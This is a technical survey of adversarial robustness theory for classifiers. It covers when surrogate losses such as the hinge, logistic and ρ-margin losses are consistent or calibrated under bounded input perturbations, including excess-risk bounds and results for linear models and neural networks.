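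For ε up to 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε is optimal, with an adversarial error of ε + (1 − ε)/4. Moving the threshold within this band adds mistakes on positive examples at the rate p₁ = 3/8 and removes mistakes on negative examples at the same rate. For ε ≥ 1/3, both constant classifiers are optimal.

At ε = 0.1, the lowest error is 0.325 and the lowest adversarial hinge risk is 0.65. Consider the score functions

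$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } x\le -0.1\\ \ \ \,1/n & \text{if } -0.1<x\le 0\\ -1/n & \text{if } 0<x\le 0.1\\ \ \ \,1 & \text{if } x>0.1.\end{cases}$$

Their adversarial hinge risk is 0.65 + 0.15/n, which tends to the minimum. However, the two halves of the band have the wrong labels, and neither half is wide enough to protect any input from the adversary. The adversary can cause a mistake on every positive input below 0.2 and every negative input above −0.2, so the error is 0.4 for every n. Unlike the example on the ball, this one has no isolated points, and its data contain information about the labels.

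The original distribution satisfies Massart's noise condition with m = 1/4, but the attacked distribution does not satisfy it for any m. An optimal attack moves the positive inputs between 0 and 0.2 and the negative inputs between −0.2 and 0 into the band, where the two classes become equally common. These inputs make up 15 per cent of the data.

The failure depends on an exact symmetry. If the label +1 had probability 0.7 instead of 0.75 on the right, p₁ would be 0.35 there and p₀ would still be 0.375 on the left. The threshold at 0.1 would then be the only optimal one in the band.

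Frank finds that when one class is more common than the other, uniqueness often fails at only a few radii. In an example with twice as many positive inputs as negative ones, the best classifier uses a threshold when ε is below about 0.225 and predicts +1 everywhere when ε is larger. Both classifiers are optimal only at the changeover. Such examples support Frank's later description of inconsistent distributions as "rather atypical", but nobody has worked out how rare they are in general.

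### Classes with a gap between them

If the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no adversarial mistakes, so the upper bound from the first section implies that every loss with φ(0) > 0 is adversarially consistent. This holds even if the data distribution has no density. Optimal classifiers may differ inside the gap and far from the data, but none of them makes a mistake on either class.

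A gap of exactly 2ε is also enough when the data have a density, because the adversary can bring the classes together only at their edges, which have probability 0. It is not enough for the two point masses at −ε and ε, where the lowest adversarial error is 1/2.

A gap can also help when the labels are noisy. Frank considers two clusters, one on each side of 0. The label is +1 with probability 1/4 in the left cluster and 3/4 in the right. These are the same probabilities as in the example with ties at every radius, but now the clusters are 2δ apart. As long as ε is at most δ, leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, and it creates no ties. Convex losses are therefore consistent for this distribution, even though a quarter of the labels disagree with the best prediction.

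### What Li and Telgarsky's training result adds

Li and Telgarsky's guarantee, in contrast, applies to convex losses on every distribution, provided that one may choose the threshold after training. It rests on a formula that splits the adversarial surrogate risk into 0/1 risks at different thresholds:

$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}R_t^\varepsilon(f-t)\,dt.$$

Here R_t^ε is the adversarial 0/1 risk with a weight of −φ′(t) on mistakes on examples labeled +1 and −φ′(−t) on mistakes on examples labeled −1. At t = 0 the two weights are equal. For the logistic loss at t = 0.5, they are 0.378 and 0.622.

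The formula shows why their guarantee does not contradict the impossibility result for convex losses. In the examples with scores of 1/n and −1/n, the misplaced labels appear only at thresholds between −1/n and 1/n. This range contributes almost nothing to the integral as n grows, so the surrogate risk can be low even when the classifier at threshold 0 is bad. A low surrogate risk does ensure that good thresholds exist. In the band example, any threshold between 1/n and 1 gives an optimal classifier, which predicts +1 for x > 0.1.

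Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training can reach the lowest surrogate risk. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0. Training starts from random weights and runs gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, updating only the hidden layer. It stops if the weights move too far from their starting values, and the final model is the iterate with the lowest adversarial training risk.

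Suppose that, as the number of training examples n grows, the network's width grows like √n and the number of training steps grows like n, with the step size and output scale set accordingly. Then the adversarial logistic risk converges with probability 1 to the lowest value that any measurable function can reach, even if the labels are noisy and the classes are not separated.

The theorem concerns the logistic risk, so it does not guarantee a low error at threshold 0. Together with Frank's theorem, however, it implies that the adversarial error of the trained networks at threshold 0 also converges to the lowest possible value if the data have a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, and the perturbations stay inside the unit ball that Li and Telgarsky assume.

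This combined guarantee is still far from ordinary practice. It requires an attacker that finds the worst perturbation at every step, and no known efficient algorithm does this for neural networks. The proof also keeps the weights close to their initial values and, for a fixed perturbation size, requires the width to grow more slowly than the number of examples. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, however, wider networks were more robust.

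### Higher dimensions

The method of listing boundary points and comparing intervals works only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, Frank proves that if the data has a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose positive region is a union of ε-balls, and also to one whose negative region is a union of ε-balls. This rules out very thin regions, but it doesn't give a way to find all optimal classifiers or to determine whether they are equivalent.

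The theorem holds in any dimension, so knowing a suitable optimal attack is enough to apply it. One example is two equally likely spherical normal distributions with the same variance and an adversary limited in the Euclidean norm. If the adversary shifts each class by ε towards the other, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on the shifted data equals the adversarial error of the flat boundary halfway between the means, so the shift is an optimal attack. If ε is less than half the distance between the means, the shifted densities are equal only on that boundary, which has probability 0. Convex losses are therefore consistent, as in one dimension.

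Nobody has such a description of the optimal attack for images and other realistic data. It is unknown whether the adversarial Bayes classifiers for these data are unique, and therefore whether the theorem guarantees that convex losses are consistent for them.

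## How far the adversarial error falls when the surrogate falls

Even where a loss is consistent, a model with a low surrogate risk can have a high adversarial error. Suppose the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed, with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 1. Let ε = 0.49, which is just below half the distance between the means, so convex losses are consistent. The lowest possible adversarial error is 0.496, and the lowest possible adversarial hinge risk is 0.992. If a model's score is 0.001 at every multiple of 0.5 and −0.001 everywhere else, the adversary can reach both scores from any input, so the adversarial error is 1. Yet the model's adversarial hinge risk is 1.001, only 0.009 above the minimum.

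This doesn't contradict consistency, which implies only that the error is close to optimal once the excess hinge risk is small enough. That threshold could be 0.01 or one in a million. To draw conclusions about a trained model, we need an inequality that bounds its excess adversarial error in terms of its excess adversarial surrogate risk, as the Ψ-transform does on clean data.

### A two-line proof for the ρ-margin loss

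Let R^ε_\* and R^ε_{φ,\*} be the lowest adversarial error and the lowest adversarial surrogate risk that any measurable score function can reach. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove that

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*}\ \le\ R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho,*}.$$

The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0/1 loss, so R^ε(f) is at most the adversarial ρ-margin risk of f. Both losses have the same lowest conditional risk, min(η, 1 − η), so their lowest adversarial risks are equal by the minimax theorems. Subtracting this common value from both sides of the inequality gives the bound.

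The bound holds for every distribution, radius and ρ. A model within 0.01 of the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk is within 0.01 of the lowest adversarial error. No smaller factor would work, because f₁₀₀ on the ball has an excess ρ-margin risk and an excess error that both equal 0.5.

The other losses each lack one of the two properties. The hinge loss is an upper bound on the 0/1 loss, but its lowest risk is twice the lowest error. The shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a lowest risk equal to the lowest error, but it isn't an upper bound because its value at margin 0 is only 0.731. Dividing it by 0.731 gives an upper bound but raises its lowest risk to 1.37 times the lowest error. From this bound alone, we can't rule out an error 37 per cent above the optimum, even for a model with the lowest possible surrogate risk.

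### A linear bound for other losses

Frank's 2025 paper covers these losses by comparing f with an optimal attack distribution Q\*. Suppose that under Q\* the probability of the label +1 differs from one half by at least m at almost every point. This is Massart's noise condition, applied to the attacked data instead of the original data. Let

$$\Delta=\phi(0)-C_\phi^*(1/2-m).$$

If Δ is positive, then

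$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\Delta}\,\Big(R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi,*}\Big).$$

The first factor is about 2.618. Losses with C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0) have a positive Δ even at m = 0, so the bound holds for them on every distribution. For convex losses and the sigmoid, the bound requires m > 0.

The proof puts numbers on the argument that showed consistency. Consider an input x with the label +1 that Q\* moves to x′. Choose a threshold β > 0 with φ(β) = φ(0) − tΔ, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that we fix at the end. There are three regions:

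- An adversary who sees f causes a mistake exactly when Q\* does. The only excess error is then the error on the attacked data, and the clean bound under Massart's condition limits it to 1/Δ times the excess surrogate risk on those data.
- The adversary causes a mistake that Q\* does not cause, and the score at x′ is at least β. Some point within reach has a loss of at least φ(0), while the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). The extra mistake therefore comes with at least tΔ of extra surrogate loss, which gives a factor of 1/(tΔ).
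- The adversary causes a mistake that Q\* does not cause, and the score at x′ lies between 0 and β. The extra surrogate loss may now be almost zero, as it is for f_n on the ball. But a score this close to 0 is far from optimal on the attacked data, where its conditional risk exceeds the minimum by at least (1 − t)Δ. This excess has to pay for the extra mistake, at a factor of 1/((1 − t)Δ), and for any error on the attacked data, at a factor of 1/Δ.

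The overall factor is the larger of 1/t and 1 + 1/(1 − t), divided by Δ. The two terms are equal at t = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, where both are (3 + √5)/2. The same argument applies to the label −1.

The table gives the whole factor, 2.618/Δ, for several losses.

| Loss | m = 0 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 5.24 | 4.36 | 3.49 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
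| Hinge | no bound | 13.1 | 5.24 |
| Sigmoid | no bound | 26.2 | 10.5 |
| Exponential | no bound | 130 | 19.5 |
| Logistic | no bound | 130 | 20.0 |

A small shift of the sigmoid gives a large factor. At m = 0, the factor rises from 11.3 to 105 as τ falls from 1 to 0.1. For the hinge loss, Δ is 2m, so the factor grows like 1/m as the attacked data come closer to ties. For the logistic loss, Δ is about 2m², so the factor grows like 1/m². Part of the difference between two losses' factors comes from scale, because halving a loss doubles its factor. Dividing the logistic loss by log 2, so that it equals 1 at margin 0, lowers its factor at m = 0.25 from 20.0 to 13.9.

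In Frank's example with two noisy clusters, m is 0.25 as long as ε is at most δ, which is half the gap between the clusters. The lowest adversarial error is also 0.25, so no model can have an excess error above 0.75. The logistic bound is therefore uninformative unless the excess logistic risk is below about 0.037. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1, the excess risk must be below 0.005 for the logistic loss and below 0.019 for the hinge loss.

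### How loose the linear bound may be

For the ρ-margin loss, the general bound gives 5.24 at m = 0, while the direct proof gives 1. Frank notes that the constant (3 + √5)/2 may not be the best possible. It is an open problem whether any of the paper's bounds is optimal.

No constant below (1/2 + m)/Δ can hold for all distributions with this m. Suppose two clusters are far apart, and the label +1 has probability 1/2 − m in one and 1/2 + m in the other. Suppose also that the score takes both values 1/n and −1/n within the adversary's reach of every input. The adversarial error is then 1, which exceeds the lowest possible error by 1/2 + m. As n grows, the surrogate risk tends to φ(0), which exceeds the lowest possible risk by Δ, so the ratio of the two excesses tends to (1/2 + m)/Δ.

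For the hinge loss at m = 0.25, the best factor lies between 1.5 and 5.24. For the logistic loss, it lies between 5.7 and 20. For the ρ-margin loss, the lower limit is 1 at every m, and the direct proof achieves this factor.

The constant also drops out when some classifier has no adversarial error at all. The lowest adversarial surrogate risk is then 0 as well, and the plain upper bound from the first section becomes a bound on the excess:

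$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\phi(0)}\Big(R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi,*}\Big)\qquad\text{if } R^{\varepsilon}_{*}=0.$$

The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge, exponential and ρ-margin losses, 1.37 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, 1.44 for the logistic loss and 2 for the sigmoid. In this case the labels are certain even on the attacked data, which corresponds to m = 1/2. The general bound would be 2.6 times as large there. The factor equals the lower limit from the construction, so no smaller factor is possible.

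### Clean noise does not determine attacked noise

The number m describes the attacked data. A noise condition that holds for the original data may not hold for the attacked data, as the earlier example with ties at every radius showed.

The two noisy clusters meet the condition only while ε is at most δ, and the hinge loss then has a factor of 5.24. If ε is slightly larger than δ, the adversary can move positive inputs from the edge of the right cluster and negative inputs from the edge of the left cluster to the same place, where the two classes are equally common. The hinge loss is then not consistent, so it has no finite factor, although the original data and their noise are unchanged. The ρ-margin loss has a factor of 1 in both cases.

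Except in the case without adversarial error, it is an open question which properties of the original data guarantee the condition for the attacked data.

### A bound for convex losses without a fixed distance from ties

With the two normal distributions, the probability of the label +1 under Q\* passes continuously through one half. Exact ties have probability 0, but no m above 0 satisfies Massart's condition. For such cases Frank replaces m with a function that measures how much of the attacked data is close to a tie:

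$$h(z)=Q^*\big(\,|\eta^*-1/2|\le z\,\big),$$

where η\* is the probability of the label +1 under Q\*. Let H be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below h. If the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, we can choose Q\* so that exact ties have no mass, and H(z) then tends to 0 as z does.

The bound applies to losses that are consistent on clean data and have C_φ\*(1/2) = φ(0), which includes every consistent convex loss. Let r be the excess adversarial surrogate risk of f, and let s = Ψ⁻¹(r/6). Then

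$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*}\ \le\ 6\left(s+\sqrt{2e\,H(s)\,\ln\frac{1}{2H(s)}}\,\right)\qquad\text{if } H(s)\le\frac{1}{2e}\approx 0.18.$$

The printed theorem omits the restriction on H(s), but its proof supports the formula only in this range. For larger values of H(s), the proof replaces the root with 1, which gives an uninformative bound of at least 6 on an error that can't exceed 1.

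The term s comes from the clean theory, where Ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate risk into excess error on a fixed distribution. The root accounts for the extra mistakes that an adversary can cause by reacting to f. The root is large when much of the attacked data lies near a tie, because scores close to 0 add little surrogate loss there. Both terms tend to 0 as r does.

For two equally likely normal distributions with means μ₀ < μ₁ and standard deviation σ, the means under the optimal attack are D = μ₁ − μ₀ − 2ε apart. If the original means are one standard deviation apart, h is concave, so H equals h and lies below its tangent at 0:

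$$H(z)\le \kappa z,\qquad \kappa=\frac{8\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,D}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

Frank's paper gives the slope as 16σ²/D, but a bound on a probability cannot depend on the unit of length, as this expression does. The lemmas in the paper's appendix lead to the formula above.

The next table uses means 0 and 1 and σ = 1. The last column shows how small the excess hinge risk must be for the bound to guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1.

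| ε | D | κ | Attacked data with η\* between 0.45 and 0.55 | Required excess hinge risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 18% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 30% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 15.9 | 68% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 160 | 100% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

As ε approaches half the distance between the means, D tends to 0 and κ grows without limit. The bound fails at ε = 0.5, which is also where convex losses stop being consistent.

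Even far from the limit, the required risks are too small to be useful in practice. The logistic loss would need a much smaller excess risk, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² at ε = 0.25, because its Ψ is quadratic near 0. Li and Telgarsky's bound, which allows the best threshold instead of 0, guarantees the same accuracy on any bounded input space at an excess logistic risk of 0.0067.

### What the square root costs

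The bound is pessimistic partly because of how it is proved. Frank traces the 6 to two steps in the proof. Averaging over the three regions gives a factor of 3, and combining the two labels gives a factor of 2. The square root, however, is unavoidable for the hinge loss.

One example uses the same normal distributions with ε = 0.25 and a score that is −1 up to x = 0.25 and 1 from x = 0.75. In between, the score alternates between 0.001 and −0.001 so finely that every interval contains both values. The adversary can cause a mistake on every input from the positive class below 1 and every input from the negative class above 0, which is half of each class. The adversarial error is therefore 0.5, which is 0.099 above its minimum of 0.401, while the adversarial hinge risk is only about 0.006 above its minimum of 0.803. On clean data, an excess hinge risk of 0.006 would limit the excess error to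 0.006.

As the band in the middle narrows, the excess error shrinks in proportion to the band's width. The excess hinge risk shrinks in proportion to the square of the width, because the attacked data in a narrower band are also closer to ties. The excess error is therefore of the order of the square root of the excess hinge risk, so no linear bound can hold for the hinge loss on this distribution, although its bound on clean data is linear.

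For the hinge loss, Frank's bound has the same square root, apart from a logarithmic factor, so any large improvement would have to come from the constants. At ε = 0.25 the gap is large. The construction produces an excess error of about 0.1 at an excess risk of 0.006, but the bound rules out an error that large only once the excess risk is down to 0.000004. For the logistic loss, the same construction gives an excess error of the order of the cube root of the excess risk, while the bound behaves roughly like the fourth root, so the rate itself may be loose.

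### Estimating the lowest surrogate risk

All these bounds depend on the excess surrogate risk, which we don't observe directly. A model with an adversarial logistic risk of 0.6 may be almost optimal on noisy data or very poor on clean, well-separated data. The ρ-margin loss avoids this problem if we only want to bound the error itself, because its lowest risk cancels against the lowest error and leaves the plain upper bound. To measure how far a model is from optimal, or to use any other loss, we need some information about the lowest surrogate risk, R^ε_{φ,\*}.

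A lower bound L on R^ε_{φ,\*} is enough, because the excess risk of f is then at most R^ε_φ(f) − L, and we can use this upper bound in place of the excess risk in any of the inequalities above. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to compute such an L for losses that are convex in the predicted probabilities, including the cross-entropy. Earlier methods of this kind covered the 0/1 loss.

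García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the lowest adversarial cross-entropy any classifier can reach on a finite data set is the minimum of a convex problem with linear constraints. Each example j has a variable ψ_j, which stands for the probability that a classifier can guarantee for the true label of j at every point within the adversary's reach. The objective is to minimise the average of −log ψ_j. The only constraint is that the variables of examples with different labels must add up to at most 1 whenever their ε-balls share a point. This is necessary because the adversary can move all these examples to the shared point, where the predicted probabilities add up to 1. Standard solvers can handle the problem, and its solution also yields an optimal robust classifier.

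In the example with inputs at −2, 0.5 and 3 and ε = 1.5, the balls around −2 and 0.5 overlap and the labels differ, so their two numbers can add up to at most 1. The ball around 3 overlaps only with the ball around 0.5, which has the same label, so the number for 3 can be 1. The risk is lowest when the numbers are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, where it equals (2/3) log 2, or 0.462. For two classes the cross-entropy is the logistic loss, and an optimal attack that moves two thirds of the data to a tie gives the same value. Since −log v is never below 1 − v, the lowest adversarial error, 1/3, is also a lower bound for this risk, but a weaker one.

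With many classes, the constraints involve groups of up to one example per class, and the number of constraints grows quickly. Keeping only the constraints for small groups, such as pairs, reduces the computation. Removing constraints can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a lower bound, though it may no longer be exact.

Several binary losses don't need this extension beyond the 0/1 loss. By the minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed, the lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest adversarial error for the sigmoid, shifted sigmoid and ρ-margin losses, and is twice that error for the hinge loss. The lowest adversarial error on a data set is the value of a linear program that keeps the same constraints, requires every ψ_j to be at least 0, and minimises the average of 1 − ψ_j.

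However, the minimum is computed on a sample, while the bounds concern the underlying distribution. On average, the lowest risk on a sample is no higher than the lowest risk on the distribution, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. The computed minimum therefore tends to err on the safe side, but it may be much too low. If no two examples with different labels are within 2ε of each other, there are no constraints between them, the minimum is 0, and the estimated excess is the model's whole surrogate risk. The large factors in the bounds magnify such errors. For the logistic loss at m = 0.25, a minimum that is 0.01 too low adds 0.2 to the limit on the excess error.

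An attack that misses the largest loss within the adversary's reach underestimates the model's surrogate risk, so the excess surrogate risk looks smaller than it is. According to Frank, no one has yet studied how the adversarial bounds combine with the number of examples a learner needs to estimate the surrogate risk.

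## Linear models, neural networks and other restricted classes

The guarantees so far assume that the score function can be any measurable function. Training searches a much smaller class H, such as linear models or neural networks of a given size. Within H, a loss that is consistent over all measurable functions can lead to the wrong model.

For example, take inputs on the real line and a class with only two score functions, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. Suppose 60 per cent of the data are at x = 0.2 with label +1, 40 per cent are at x = 1 with label −1, and an attack can move each input by at most ε = 0.1. Some measurable function classifies both inputs correctly under attack. But f(x) = x misclassifies the second input and f(x) = −x misclassifies the first, so the lowest adversarial error in the class is 0.4.

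| Adversarial risk | f(x) = x | f(x) = −x |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 loss | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hinge | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.942 | 0.649 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.783 | 0.681 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All four surrogate risks are lower for f(x) = −x, even though it makes more mistakes. The input at 1 is further from the boundary than the input at 0.2, so changing the sign of f changes its surrogate loss much more. The 0/1 loss does not depend on this distance. The conflict disappears if f can be any measurable function, because the scores at the two inputs can then be chosen separately.

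A loss is *H-consistent* if, for every distribution, every sequence of models in H whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest value in H also has adversarial 0/1 risk approaching its lowest value in H. *H-calibration* is the corresponding condition at a single input x with a fixed probability η of the label +1. It requires every model in H that is close to optimal for the surrogate at x to be close to optimal for the adversarial 0/1 loss there. As with unrestricted functions, consistency implies calibration. The converse can fail in a restricted class because, as in the example with two inputs, the best model for one input may differ from the best model for the other.

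### Linear models and a shifted 0/1 loss

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) began the study of calibration under attack with linear models, in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They later corrected the paper, and the results below follow the corrected version unless stated otherwise. The inputs lie in the unit ball, the adversary moves them by up to ε < 1 in the Euclidean norm, and the score is f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1.

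The adversary can lower the margin of a linear model by at most ε‖w‖, which equals ε because w has length 1. It can therefore cause a mistake exactly when y·f(x) ≤ ε, so the adversarial 0/1 loss for these models is the ordinary 0/1 loss shifted right by ε. If the length of w were not fixed, the threshold would be ε‖w‖ and would differ between models.

At an input with score α, the expected adversarial 0/1 loss is

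$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\alpha|\le\varepsilon\\ 1-\eta & \text{if } \alpha>\varepsilon\\ \eta & \text{if } \alpha<-\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

If the input is at distance ε or less from the origin, every linear model's score is between −ε and ε, so all models are equally bad and calibration places no condition on the loss. If the distance is r > ε, the possible scores range from −r to r. A calibrated loss must then give every score between −ε and ε a conditional risk that exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed positive amount.

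Convex losses fail this requirement when both labels are equally likely, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is lowest at α = 0, where the adversary can cause a mistake whichever label is correct. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it replaces φ(α) with φ(α − ε), which is also convex.

For non-convex losses, Bao and colleagues consider bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses whose conditional risk has no interior dip: as the score increases, the risk may rise and then fall, but it never falls and then rises. They also assume φ(−α) > φ(α) for α between ε and 1. Such a loss is calibrated for linear models exactly when

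$$\phi(\varepsilon)+\phi(-\varepsilon)>\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\in(\varepsilon,1].$$

Without an interior dip, the best score at an input is always one of the two extremes, −r or r. When the two labels are equally likely, the inequality makes both extremes strictly better than any score the adversary can exploit.

| Loss, applied to the original margin | Calibrated for linear models |
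|---|---|
| Any convex loss | never |
| Sigmoid moved right by τ | if τ > 0 |
| Ramp from 1 at τ − 1 down to 0 at τ + 1 | if 1 − ε < τ < 1 + ε |
| Squared hinge capped at 1, moved right by τ | if 0 ≤ τ ≤ ε |
| ρ-margin | if ρ > ε |

Adversarial training shifts the ordinary sigmoid to the right by ε, so its adversarial version is calibrated for these linear models. It is not calibrated over all measurable functions, because some of them take tiny scores of both signs close together, which a linear model with weights of length 1 cannot do.

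### What the 2020 paper got wrong

The original paper defined the lowest conditional risk as a minimum over both models and inputs, instead of over models at a given input. It therefore compared φ(ε) + φ(−ε) only with φ(1) + φ(−1), the value at the largest score possible anywhere in the unit ball.

The ramp loss with τ = 0.5 shows the difference. At ε = 0.1, the sum φ(α) + φ(−α) is 1.5 for all scores up to 0.5 and falls to 1.25 at a score of 1, so the loss passes the old test. But at an input 0.3 from the origin, the score can be at most 0.3. When both labels are equally likely there, every possible score, including 0, gives the same expected loss, so the loss is not calibrated at that input.

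Bao and colleagues also claimed that calibration implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) disproved this claim, and Bao and colleagues withdrew it.

The corrected version adds a positive result for convex losses under Massart's noise condition, which requires |2η − 1| to be at least some ξ > 0 at almost every input. The hinge loss is then calibrated for linear models, because its conditional risk falls steadily as the score moves towards the more likely label, so the best score is the extreme one. The logistic loss also needs ξ > tanh(ε/2), because its best unrestricted score, log(η/(1 − η)), exceeds ε only if η is large enough. At ε = 0.1, the more likely label must have a probability above 0.525.

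This result doesn't make convex losses consistent for linear models. In the example with two inputs, the labels contain no noise, so the condition holds with ξ = 1, but the hinge and logistic losses still lead to the worse model.

### Neural networks and other classes

Awasthi and colleagues extend the negative result to larger classes. They call an input *distinguishing* if some model in H is positive on the whole ε-ball around it and another is negative on the whole ball. If H has such an input and contains the constant function 0, no convex loss is H-calibrated under adversarial training. They applied this to networks with one hidden layer in the 2021 preprint, and added deeper networks in the conference version. They prove the result separately for generalised linear models, which have the form g(w·x) + b, where g is continuous and non-decreasing and b has a sufficiently large range.

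The proof considers a distinguishing input where both labels are equally likely. For a convex loss, the model that always outputs 0 has the lowest possible conditional risk there, φ(0). Awasthi and colleagues count a score of 0 as a mistake for both labels, so this model has an adversarial error of 1, while a model with one sign on the whole ball has an error of 1/2. The result for networks does not depend on this convention. If a network takes both signs in the ball, dividing its output weights by n makes its surrogate risk approach φ(0) as n grows, while its adversarial error stays at 1.

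The adversarial ρ-margin loss, in contrast, is H-calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning a class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Symmetric classes include linear models with weights of length 1 and ordinary neural networks.

This literature uses two versions of calibration. In the uniform version, one tolerance δ for the surrogate must work for all inputs and all values of η. In the weaker version, δ may depend on the input and on η. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses the weaker version. This strengthens the negative results, because convex losses fail even the easier test, and the positive results no longer require unbounded weights or biases. For linear models, the paper states the condition for the ordinary ρ-margin loss as ρ > 1, but its own criterion gives ρ > ε, as in the later conference paper. Uniform calibration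 is still necessary for an informative bound on the excess error that holds for all distributions.

### Calibrated losses that are not consistent

To show that calibration and consistency differ, Awasthi and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from the unit circle and use linear models, each described by the angle of its weight vector. In the version they simulate, ε is √2/2. All inputs in the right half of the circle have label +1. Those in the lower left quarter have label −1, and those in the upper left quarter have label −1 with probability 3/4.

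With such a large radius, a linear model can protect only the inputs within 45 degrees of its weight vector or of the opposite direction. When the weight vector is at 45 degrees, these are the inputs in the upper right and lower left quarters, which have no label noise. The model classifies all of them correctly and fails on the other half, so its adversarial error is 0.5, the lowest possible for a linear model. When the weight vector is at 0 degrees, the protected region includes part of the noisy quarter, and the error rises to 0.531.

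A surrogate loss also depends on the margins of inputs that no model at a nearby angle can protect. Turning the weight vector slightly changes the surrogate risk only through the angles at which the label probability jumps. At the best angle, the contributions of these jumps add up to a positive multiple of

$$\phi(-\varepsilon)-\phi(\varepsilon).$$

If φ is larger at −ε than at ε, a slightly smaller angle gives a lower surrogate risk, so the best classifier doesn't minimise that risk.

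The simulation approximated all risks with 10 million samples and searched over a grid of angles. It used the hinge, logistic, sigmoid and ramp losses, each shifted right by 0.2. The best angles for these losses were between 0.129 and 0.142 radians, with adversarial errors between 0.5257 and 0.5263. The best angle for the adversarial 0/1 loss was 0.785 radians. The calibrated sigmoid loss did no better than the uncalibrated hinge loss.

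The excess error of about 0.026 is small, but more data would not remove it. The simulation applied the losses to the original margins, so it did not include the full shift that adversarial training would add. This makes no difference for the hinge loss, because all margins on the circle are in the part where the loss is linear. With or without the extra shift, its best weight vector points in the direction of the average of y·x, at an angle of arctan(1/7), or 0.142 radians.

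### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

Awasthi and colleagues' theorem applies when H is the class of linear models with weights of length 1. It states that, without assumptions on the distribution, a surrogate is not consistent in the adversarial setting if it is either a continuous function of the original margin or the largest value of a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin within the adversary's reach. The paper's abstract says this of every continuous surrogate, which, read out of context, contradicts Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 theorem that the ρ-margin loss is consistent for every distribution.

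The proof in the 2021 preprint has a gap. It uses a family of circle distributions, pairs each distribution with a different radius, and concludes that a consistent loss must satisfy φ(−ε) = φ(ε) for every ε. For one fixed radius, the family excludes only losses with different values at −ε and ε. The adversarial ρ-margin loss equals 1 at both, because it is φ_ρ(α − ε) for an original margin α. On the simulated circle, its minimum is at exactly 45 degrees for every ρ.

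The example with two inputs fills this gap for the ρ-margin loss by showing that it is not consistent for linear models at any fixed radius. On the real line, the linear models with weights of length 1 are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. For any ρ and any ε below 1, we can move the first input close enough to ε that its adversarial loss is almost 1 under either model. The input at 1 then determines which model has the lower surrogate risk, although it makes up only 40 per cent of the data.

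Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem remains valid because it allows every measurable function. Neural networks of a fixed size lie between the two cases. If the lowest adversarial surrogate risk in H equals the lowest over all measurable functions, every minimising sequence in H is also a minimising sequence among all measurable functions, so the positive theorem applies. For the ρ-margin loss, the linear bound of Frank and Niles-Weed shows what happens if the two values are merely close:

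$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*}\ \le\ \underbrace{R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho}(f)-\inf_{g\in H}R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho}(g)}_{\text{left by training}}+\underbrace{\inf_{g\in H}R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho}(g)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho,*}}_{\text{due to the class}}.$$

In the example with two inputs, the second part is 0.64, since a measurable function with large scores has zero ρ-margin loss on both inputs. The bound therefore allows the 0.6 error of f(x) = −x. A network that can represent nearly optimal robust score functions would make the second part small, but it is hard to check whether a given network can.

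### Conditions for consistency within a class

A loss can be consistent for a restricted class on particular distributions. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for a loss φ of the original margin under three assumptions:

- φ is H-calibrated for the adversarial 0/1 loss.
- Some model in H has no adversarial error.
- Some model in H reaches the lowest surrogate risk that any measurable function can reach on the original data.

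For linear models, the second assumption can be relaxed to require only that some linear model achieves the lowest adversarial error of any measurable function. If the best model in H has a surrogate risk slightly above the lowest possible, the guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount.

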